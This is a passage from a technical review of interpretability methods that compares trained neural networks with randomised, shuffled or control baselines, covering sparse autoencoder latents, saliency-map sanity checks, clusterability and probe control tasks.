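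### A one-layer transformer and a chess model

Two earlier comparisons of trained and random models found a clear difference. The first, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. The analysis covered 512 hidden units and more than 4,000 latents, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*.

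The difference between this result and the one for Pythia may come from where the autoencoders were attached. Bricken and colleagues analysed hidden units, whose activations are computed by multiplying by the layer's weights and applying a non-linear step. Heap and colleagues analysed the residual stream, which is a sum that includes the token's own vector. Random weights scramble the hidden units directly but only add to the residual stream, so single tokens could be easier to find in the residual stream of an untrained model. The Pythia experiments can't test this explanation because they used only the residual stream. A fair test would attach autoencoders to both places in the same untrained model and score the latents in the same way.

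The number of layers is a less convincing explanation. In the early layers of Pythia, the trained model's latents are nearly as closely tied to single tokens as those of the randomised models, and the difference in entropy appears only in later layers. A one-layer model should therefore, if anything, show a smaller effect of training than a deep one.

The second comparison is the chess result that Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024. Heap and colleagues explain it by the link between rarity and meaning in text, but they did not test this explanation on a board game. Their experiments with artificial data show only how sparse latents can arise in a random network. The explanation also requires that the sparse patterns in text, unlike those in chess, match concepts that people can name.

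That claim can be tested within chess alone. Some facts about a position, such as an attack on the queen, are true much less often than others. If the explanation is right, the latents of an untrained chess model should match the rare facts better than the common ones, at least when the recent moves reveal them.

The choice of measure could also explain some of the contrast. In chess, researchers can check a latent against known facts, such as whether a knight stands on a particular square. A latent that responds to one move in the game record would easily get a good label, because "this move" is easy to describe and recognise. But it would predict the position badly, because that depends on all the earlier moves. An untrained model could therefore get good label scores but do poorly on known facts, even if the same analysis found equally simple latents in chess and in text.

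### Labelled units in an image and sound network

*Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) had already compared a trained network's labels and clusters with those of an untrained one. The network receives a video frame and one second of sound, and predicts whether they come from the same moment of the same video. One part processes the image, another processes the sound, and a third combines the results. Training needs no hand-labelled data, because the videos already pair sounds with images. The trained network was right 74 to 78% of the time, depending on the videos, compared with 50% for guessing. In an informal test, people did only a few percentage points better.

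Arandjelović and Zisserman ranked test images by how strongly they activated each of the 512 units at the end of the network's image part, and did the same for sounds. The top examples for some units all showed the same action, such as playing the accordion or mowing a lawn. With the dead salmon study in mind, they asked whether a few units among many could show such patterns by chance. They thought this unlikely with only 512 units, but they repeated the analysis on a network with random weights anyway.

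The test videos belonged to 34 classes of action. A class counted as having its own unit if at least four of some unit's top five examples came from that class. A second count lowered the threshold to three of five.

| Classes with their own unit, out of 34 | Expected by chance | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, at least four of five | Almost none | 1 | 10 |
| Sounds, at least four of five | Almost none | 1 | 11 |
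| Images, at least three of five | About 4 | 4 | 23 |
| Sounds, at least three of five | About 4 | 3 | 20 |

The chance column shows what to expect if the classes are equally common and each unit ranks the examples at random. A given unit then has a probability of about 0.0083 of having at least three of its top five examples come from the same class. Among 512 units, about four would meet this looser requirement by chance, nearly always for different classes, so the untrained network did no better than random rankings. A unit would meet the stricter requirement by chance in only about one in 16 such networks, so the single class found in each part of the untrained network may reflect a little real structure in the input.

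These results differ sharply from those for Pythia, partly because the two tests allowed different labels. Llama could write any label that fitted a latent, including the name of a token. Arandjelović and Zisserman accepted only 34 classes of action, and a single patch of colour or sound is not an action. A person free to write any label might well have found some untrained units whose top images shared the same colours or layout. The low counts show that the untrained units are not selective for actions, but they don't rule out other labels.

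Arandjelović and Zisserman checked whether one trained unit that responded to pictures of sky was simply detecting the colour blue. It did not respond to water, which activated other units instead, so "blue" was too broad a label.

As with AlexNet's butterfly unit, the top examples alone don't show that any of these units reliably detects its class. The comparison shows only that training made such units much more common.

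### Clusters and probes in the same network

Arandjelović and Zisserman also used k-means to sort the videos' activation vectors into 64 clusters, then compared the clusters with the 34 classes. They measured the agreement by *normalised mutual information*. Mutual information measures how much knowing a video's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. It adds up the quantity that Azhar used to assign content to regions, over all combinations of class and cluster. Dividing the total by the amount of information in the groupings puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

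| Agreement between clusters and classes | Images | Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to clusters | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Untrained network | 0.204 | 0.219 |
| Trained network | 0.409 | 0.330 |

Random assignment scores above zero because the clusters are small. If each cluster held one video, knowing a video's cluster would always be enough to identify its class, however meaningless the grouping. For r clusters, c classes and N videos, the mutual information expected by chance is roughly (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N), using natural logarithms. With about 1,900 videos in the test set, this gives 0.55, or about 0.14 after normalisation, which is close to the measured 0.165.

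Arandjelović and Zisserman report that training improved on the best random baseline by 50 to 100%. This understates the difference, because random assignment alone would get most of the untrained network's score. The untrained image part scores 0.039 above random assignment and the trained one 0.244, about six times as much. For sounds, the figures are 0.054 and 0.165, about three times as much. The untrained clusters, particularly those for sounds, thus contain some information about the actions, but most of the information in the trained clusters came from training.

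The team also drew two-dimensional maps of the activation vectors, in which similar vectors lie close together. They saw many groups of videos with the same action in the trained network's map and none in the untrained network's. The agreement scores show that the untrained network did have some such structure, so a map without visible groups does not prove that there is none. In the trained network's map, the images of typing formed two groups, one with hands on the keyboard and one mostly without. This distinction makes sense for the task, because visible hands make the sound of typing more likely, but nobody had given the network a label for it.

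The same design looks very different when tested with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Arandjelović and Zisserman used probes on trained and untrained networks to recognise everyday sounds, acoustic scenes such as a busy street, and objects in photographs.

| Probe accuracy | Guessing | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of everyday sound | 2% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
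| 10 acoustic scenes | 10% | 85% | 93% |
| 1,000 kinds of object in photographs | 0.1% | 12.9% | 32.3% |

The untrained network's margin over guessing was 78% of the trained network's for everyday sounds, 90% for acoustic scenes and 40% for photographs. On the acoustic scenes, the probe on the untrained network's activations outperformed several earlier systems, the best of which scored 78%.

The probe can combine thousands of activations, 6,144 for each second of sound, and it learns from labelled examples which combinations are useful. A single unit has to be selective on its own, and k-means uses no labels. The tests also differ in that the probes read an earlier stage of the network than the one with the 512 units, and they used other datasets. Still, it is plausible that random weights spread the information about a sound over many units, where a probe can collect it, without concentrating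 it in any one of them. A researcher who looked only at selective units would therefore have attributed nearly all of the network's ability to distinguish sounds to training, but would have attributed little of it to training if they had used only probes.

The face-selective units in untrained image networks are consistent with the low counts for actions, because a unit can qualify as face-selective with a modest difference in its average response, even if few of its top five images show a face.

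## Attribution maps and the weight-randomisation test

The experiments on Pythia and on the image and sound network used untrained networks to check claims about trained ones. Attribution-map researchers use randomised networks to check the method that produces the maps. A map should show which parts of an input affected a particular network's output. If randomising the network's weights barely changes the map, the map reveals little about what the trained network did.

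### Gradient maps and guided backpropagation

A *gradient map* scores each part of the input by the rate at which the output would change if that part changed slightly. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the output is usually the score of one class. *Backpropagation* computes all the rates at once. It starts with a signal of 1 at the output and sends it back through the layers, multiplying by the weight of each connection and adding signals that meet at the same unit. It stops any signal that reaches an inactive hidden unit, because a slight change in the input would leave that unit at zero.

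The small network that sorts legal from sports sentences has trained output weights of 1 and −1. A sentence with one "plaintiff" and one "goal" activates both hidden units. The gradient for "plaintiff" is 1 × 0.08 through unit 1 plus −1 × −0.05 through unit 2, or 0.13. For "goal" it is −0.03 − 0.06, or −0.09. Removing each word in turn gave scores of +0.10 and −0.04 instead. The scores differ from the gradients because removing either word switches off one of the units, while a gradient describes only small changes.

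*Guided backpropagation* changes one step of the backward pass. At each hidden unit it also stops any negative signal, so a signal continues only if it is positive and the unit is active. In the example, the signal that reaches unit 2 is −1, so it stops there. Only unit 1 contributes to the map, which gives "plaintiff" 0.08 and "goal" −0.03 and omits the evidence against "legal" that passes through unit 2. Guided maps look cleaner, however. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, describes plain gradients as very noisy and notes that guided maps have many more pixels at zero.

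Several other methods build on the gradient. *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. *GradCAM* uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer, which produces a coarse heat map. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map.

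### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, the *model parameter randomisation test*, they computed the map for an image, replaced some or all of the network's weights with random ones, and computed the map again. The cascading version randomises the layer nearest the output first, then one more layer at each step until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, to show how much the map depends on that layer.

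The team used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They measured the similarity of two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, once with signs and once without. For the ImageNet maps they added two measures designed for pictures. One compares the directions of edges, and the other, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The average similarity between gradient maps and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a clearly higher value means two maps have something in common.

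The second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it matched more than 95% of those labels. It could do this only by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, which had learned how images relate to their true labels. If a method gave the same maps whether a network was trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses or with randomly assigned ones, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

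| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looks similar, but the signs change | Digit still visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive scores |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and GradCAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. For example, they tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got after randomising every weight.

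The result for GradCAM is less certain because it depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, GradCAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as the maps from the two methods that failed. The team set no threshold for how much a map has to change to pass.

### Why a map of edges survives

Some of the maps resembled the output of an *edge detector*, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use a trained network, so randomising a network can't affect it. The edges it marks can still look like a good explanation, since people would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

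Adebayo and colleagues showed how a random network can produce edges in a gradient map. Their example is a *convolutional* layer, in which every hidden unit applies the same few weights to a different small patch of the image. In a one-dimensional version, the image is a row of pixels. Each unit computes a weighted sum of three neighbouring pixels, negative sums become zero, and the output is the sum of all the units. The first five pixels have a brightness of 1 and the next five 3, so the edge is between pixels 5 and 6. The table gives the gradient maps for two random sets of weights.

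| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Map for weights 0.5, −0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Map for weights 0.6, 0.3, −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both maps are flat away from the edge and uneven around it. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units covering it are active. In a uniform area, these units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the scores vary. Some random weights leave every unit active and produce a flat map, but a layer with many sets of weights will usually include some that produce a map that shows the edge.

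This derivation covers only one layer and the plain gradient. The plain gradient passed the test in deep networks, so the derivation can't fully explain why guided backpropagation failed. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) gives a more specific reason by showing mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

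Integrated gradients and gradient × input keep the outline of the image because they multiply gradients by the input. A digit on a black background therefore remains visible even if the gradients are random.

### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by part of the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. In a response to that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

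One choice was to include the black pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large map is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

The correlation between two unrelated maps would be 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, as in a typical MNIST image, so the maps would seem almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It stayed there because both maps still contained the image's brightness as a factor.

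The other choice was to ignore signs, so a pixel that counted as evidence for a digit in one map and against it in the other looked the same in both. When the signs were restored, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

Adebayo and colleagues addressed these points in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting correlations with and without signs. They also found that the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero. They kept the warning about appearance, because viewers could still make out the bird after they randomised several blocks of the network. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that visualisation needs more work. So the numbers from integrated gradients depend on the weights, but a common way of displaying them hides this. The criticism doesn't undermine the result for guided backpropagation,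 whose maps barely changed.

### Randomising from the output down

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a correct map should then stay partly the same. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should score about zero before and after randomisation.

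Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a randomised unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at least five times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the weights are normally distributed, the weak group has at most a 6% chance of contributing more than the strong group when the strong group's total contribution is positive. The image regions behind the strong activations will therefore usually dominate a correct map, even if the network's answer has changed completely.

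Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores because much of the signal had bypassed the layer. An accurate attribution map would therefore not have changed completely.

The argument is weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remain. In the X-ray example, every weight was random and the guided backpropagation map still looked the same. Some similarity may be legitimate because random layers can pass on the structure of an image, but it can't come from anything the network learned.

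Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the remedy of randomising layers from the input up. In either direction, the networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer. But the maps changed faster from the input up, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected from the output down. The direction of randomisation therefore explains much of the size of the differences between methods, but reversing it changed their ranking only slightly.

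### Noisy maps score well

A method that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would do extremely well on the test, because two unrelated random maps have a similarity of about zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps that are not negatively related, the expected value of the similarity measure SSIM is closest to zero when the maps are unrelated.

Noise also lowers the similarity of maps that share a pattern. If two maps share a pattern but half the variance in each is unrelated noise, their correlation is 0.5 instead of 1. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so plain gradient maps may change more than guided ones partly because they are noisier.

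Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with *occlusion*, which measures how fast a class score falls as researchers blur the regions that a map ranks highest. On occlusion, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has its own problem, because it feeds the network unnatural images. Their version may also favour guided backpropagation, because blurring does the most damage where there are edges, and a map that traces edges ranks those regions highest.

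To reduce noise, Hedström and colleagues average each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it. In this *smooth* version of the test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, as Binder's argument predicts, while guided backpropagation scored about the same. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

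Binder and colleagues do not dispute that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

### The outcome depends on the task

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct attribution map will highlight the digit for a trained network and may well do the same for a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar maps on such a task are no evidence against the attribution method. ImageNet photographs can have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

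Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The first photograph came from one group of five classes and the second from another group, and only the first determined the correct label. The guided backpropagation map for a trained network with 77% accuracy highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both photographs. In another task, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation maps for the trained and random networks again differed clearly.

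These examples refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. On ordinary photographs, however, the maps may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues proposed rejecting a method only when the changes it ignores matter for the task, and that reasoning still applies here. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, without similarity scores. They accept the principle behind the test, but because plain and guided maps both passed on their tasks, they don't think it gives a reason to prefer either.

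The type of network also affects the test's result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested networks that locate objects in photographs. In one, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced maps with a checkerboard pattern for both trained and random weights, which made the maps more similar.

### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

Hedström and colleagues' second revision, the *efficient* test, does without similarity measures and intermediate steps. It compares how complex the map is before and after randomising the whole network. They sort the pixel scores into 100 bins by value and calculate the entropy H with the same formula as for token entropy, using the share of pixels in each bin. The test score is

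(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained.

Suppose 80% of a trained network's pixel scores fall into one bin and 20% into another. With natural logarithms, H is then 0.50. If the random network's scores spread evenly over four bins, H rises to 1.39 and the test score is 1.77. Hedström and colleagues count a rise as good because a random network's answers are less certain, so their attribution maps should be less orderly.

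The efficient test needs only two maps per image, but it also measures something different, because its bins don't record where a score occurs. If randomisation moved every highlight to another part of the image without changing the scores, the test score would be zero even though the map had changed. A low test score is therefore not evidence that a map doesn't depend on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten attribution methods and a control that assigned random scores. No method was best on every task, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The random control correctly ranked lower than in the original test, but on some tasks a real method, such as GradCAM or SmoothGrad, ranked below it.

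They also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test gives nearly the same results after a slight disturbance to the images or the network, and different results after a severe one. The average score over 16 combinations of task and methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. One of the revisions scored higher than the original in every combination, but often by less than the variation between runs.

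Researchers still use both the original test and its revisions. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its new attribution method passes the cascading test. *REPEAT* (2024) uses the efficient version to save computation, and applies it to estimates of a map's uncertainty rather than to the map itself. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) combines the efficient test with a comparison of the maps for the correct class and another class, using satellite and aerial images.

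A result from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows why it helps to randomise layers separately as well as in a cascade. Cascading randomisation through four layers, in either direction, kept the correlation with the original map between −0.18 and 0.30. Randomising one of the layers alone left the correlation at 0.92. The cascading results did not reveal that the map hardly depended on that layer, although it did depend on the network as a whole.

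### What passing the test shows

Hedström and colleagues found that randomising the network changed the maps at least slightly for every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, so every method passed if any change was enough. Adebayo and colleagues had failed guided backpropagation because its maps hardly changed. The two studies used different networks and prepared the maps differently, but they also differed on whether a real change too small to notice in the picture counts as a pass.

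A pass shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that the map is correct. In the small network, a faulty program that reversed every sign would give "plaintiff" −0.13 and "goal" +0.09, which is wrong about both words. It would still get the same correlation as the correct program, because reversing the signs in two maps leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Evidence that a map is correct has to come from a task with a known answer, such as the paired photographs, or from changing the parts of the input that the map highlights and observing the output.

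## Choosing what to randomise

Randomising a single layer can leave an attribution map almost unchanged, while randomising several layers changes it completely. What is randomised matters just as much for labels, clusters and probes. Every null model keeps some part of the original system, and a finding that also appears in the null model could come from any part it keeps. Researchers therefore need a null model that removes what their claim is about.

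*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising a whole network, such as re-initialising one block of layers, rotating the activations and using a partly trained network. According to the paper, these are easy to build and each tests a different hypothesis. The table below lists them with the other null models in this literature.

| Null model | Question | What stays in place |
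|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (step-0) | Was the finding there before training? | The network's design and its inputs |
| Noise with the trained weights' mean and variance | Does the finding depend on more than the overall size of the weights? | The design, the inputs and the size of the weights |
| The same noise, with trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? | As above, plus the learned token vectors |
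| The network's own weights, shuffled | Does it matter which connection has which weight? | Every weight value in each layer |
| One block re-initialised | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? | All other trained layers |
| Random rotation of the activations | Is the finding about single units or about the space as a whole? | All distances and angles between activation vectors |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Does the finding require a real link between inputs and labels? | The training procedure, the inputs and the mix of labels |
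| Control task | Could the probe have memorised the task? | The whole trained network |
| Partly trained checkpoint | When did the finding appear? | Everything learned up to that point |
| Noise inputs | Does the finding require meaningful input? | All the trained weights |
| Autoencoder with random parts | Did training those parts matter? | The trained language model and the rest of the autoencoder |

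Rotating the activations is useless as a null model for k-means with Euclidean distance or for the best accuracy of a linear probe. It can't change either result, because both depend only on how the activation vectors lie relative to one another. Rotation can change the labels of single units, however. In the two-unit network for legal and sports sentences, the activation vectors were (0.16, 0) and (0, 0.18). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.11, 0.11) and (−0.13, 0.13). They are still 0.24 apart, but the second unit now has almost the same value for both sentences, so there is no reason to label it a detector for either.

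When one block is re-initialised in a network with a residual stream or skip connections, information can bypass the block, so a finding may survive even though the block normally contributes to it. A finding may also disappear because the later layers receive activations unlike any they met in training, so its absence is weak evidence about what the block had learned. A partly trained checkpoint has already learned something, so if it gives the same result as the finished network, the network may just have learned the feature early.

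### Initial weights and matched noise

An untrained baseline can use a network's initial (step-0) weights or random noise matched to its trained weights, and the two can give different results. Heap and colleagues found that models re-randomised with matched noise were closer to the trained models than the step-0 models were on standard measures of autoencoder quality. The difference was clearest in the total activity of the latents in the larger models. They suspect that the cause is the size of the weights, which can change greatly during training. Only the matched noise reflects that change.

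The size of the vectors that the layers add determines how much of the residual stream is still the token's own vector. Suppose the token's vector has length 1 and each of 32 layers adds a vector at right angles to it and to all the others. The token's vector then accounts for 76% of the final squared length if the added vectors have length 0.1, but only 3% if they have length 1. The added vectors also depend on the token, so an autoencoder may be able to identify the token in both cases, but the activation vectors it has to reconstruct are very different.

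The step-0 network is better than matched noise for testing whether training produced a feature, because matched noise keeps some of what training changed, such as the size of the weights. If a finding appears with matched noise but not at step 0, training contributed to it, though perhaps only by making the weights larger. Using both null models can separate the effect of the weights' size from the effect of their arrangement.

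Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings preserves much more of what the network learned. Heap and colleagues mention a study by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of transformers with random layers and found that the models learned surprisingly capable algorithms. Those embeddings had adapted to the random layers, unlike the ones in the Pythia experiments. Still, if a finding survives only when the trained embeddings are kept, it reflects something the network learned in its embeddings rather than its layers.

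Matching the mean and variance also discards the shape of the distribution. Four weights of 0, 0, 0 and 2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Drawing four new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would usually give weights of moderate size instead of one large weight and three zeros. Shuffling the original weights keeps all four values and changes only their positions.

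### Shuffling a network's own weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones and with copies whose weights had been shuffled. They looked for groups of hidden units connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. The method groups units rather than inputs, and uses only the weights.

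The team trained five networks of each kind to classify MNIST digits. An algorithm divided each network into 12 groups, trying to keep as much connection weight as possible inside them. The team then calculated the share of each group's connection weight that led outside it, and compared each network with 50 shuffles of its own weights. The percentages below are averages of this share over the 12 groups, and a lower percentage means more distinct groups. Twelve equal groups chosen without regard to the weights would score about 92%.

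| Network | Fresh random weights | Trained weights | Shuffled trained weights | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 85–87% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, with an L1 penalty | 85–87% | 75.5% | 54.2% | 0 of 5 |
| Fully connected, with dropout and pruning | 85–87% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Convolutional | 91% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0 of 5 |

All four kinds of network are more divided into groups than networks with fresh random weights. Comparing each network with a shuffled version, which has the same weights in random positions, removes or reverses this result for two of the four kinds. The convolutional networks are no more divided than their shuffled versions. The networks with an *L1 penalty*, which penalises the size of every weight and so pushes many towards zero, are far less divided than theirs.

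The likely reason is that the penalty leaves only a few large weights. When these are scattered at random, they tend to link small sets of units that have almost no connection to the rest of the network. The large weights in a trained network can't be scattered so freely, because signals have to get from the input to the output. Someone who compared these networks only with fresh random weights would wrongly conclude that training had organised the units into groups, when it had made most of the weights small and then arranged them in a way that worked against separate groups.

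The networks in the third row used *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, and *pruning*, which removed 90% of the weights. The shuffles show that having few weights, with the sizes that training gave them, accounts for the drop from about 86% to 77%, and that the arrangement of those weights accounts for the rest, to 70%. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the weights that survived pruning, which preserves the pattern of connections. This produced groups that were more distinct than those in the ordinary shuffles but less distinct than those in the trained networks, so both the choice of connections and the weights on them contributed.

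The null model can also change which of two trained networks seems more divided. Filan and colleagues put two small pictures of clothing side by side. In the first task, both pictures came from the same class. In the second, they came from random classes and the network had to add the two class numbers, so it could usefully process the halves separately. The raw scores, where lower means more divided, slightly favoured the first network, at 81.5% against 82.3%. But the first network scored only about 1 percentage point lower than its shuffles, while the second scored about 3 points lower, as the team had predicted.

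Shuffles also control for the network's design. Inception v3 scores very low, at 24.2%, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular design. Its shuffles share that design and score 24.5%, so training accounts for only a small part of the result.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the groups depend on real images, by training networks on pictures made of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 pictures, the networks could not learn the labels, and before pruning their groups were no more distinct than at the start. With 3,000 pictures, networks without dropout memorised every label. After pruning, these networks scored 72.9%, compared with 76.3% for their shuffles, which is at least as good as the 74.0% for similar networks trained on MNIST. Weight updates alone therefore don't produce the groups, but memorising meaningless data does. A network with distinct groups has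 probably fitted its training data, but that data may have contained nothing worth learning.

*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a later thesis, keeps the trained network intact and compares each group of units found by the algorithm with a null model, a random set of units of the same size from the same layer. It tests how much the network's performance drops without the group, and how consistently the group's units respond to the same features of the input. Some but not all of the groups were important or coherent by these standards. The first test gives evidence about whether the network uses a group, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

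### Control tasks

Another way to test a probe is to leave the network unchanged and randomise the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping it wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, each word's label was drawn from the 45 real tags in proportion to how common the tags are. "Plaintiff" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such a *control task*, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

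The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

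The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. When the task was the harder one of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

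Shrinking the hidden layer made the probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way of constraining them, did not reliably help. Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. This fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained networks fall far behind trained ones when the probe has little data to memorise.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes memorising easier because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

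If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the method on this basis. The method assumes that the probe must have supplied the random labels because the network's activations can't contain them, but the labels follow directly from the words, which the activations do contain. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, was the least selective of three on a control task, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

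This objection makes selectivity a poor way to rank probes that read the activations differently, but it weakens the original warning less. If a probe can learn thousands of arbitrary pairings, it may also be tagging words by learning pairings, wherever it finds the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang recommend using control tasks alongside random networks. An untrained network can pass on information about neighbouring words as well as the word itself, and a control task that depends on one word at a time doesn't measure how much a probe gains from the neighbours.

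The random labels must also follow a rule, such as giving a word the same label each time it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as giving inputs random labels. If each occurrence of a word got its own random label, nothing a probe learned from one set of sentences would apply to another. Even a very large probe would then score at chance on new text, so every probe would look selective.

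*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control of roughly this kind. It shuffles whole label sequences between inputs, so the labels keep their usual order but no longer match the input. For parity, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The real probes therefore weren't relying only on a symbol's position in the string. The control doesn't measure how much a probe could compute or memorise by itself, because no probe could do well on the shuffled labels.

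### Freezing part of a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder trained on a language model's activations has two sets of learned weights, which researchers can randomise while leaving the language model unchanged. The *encoder* calculates how active each latent is for a given activation vector, and the *decoder* holds the latents' directions.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions. In the *frozen decoder*, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns. In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, while training sets the decoder's directions and the threshold at which latents become active. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder's directions start random and training can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

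The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, with about 160 latents active per token.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
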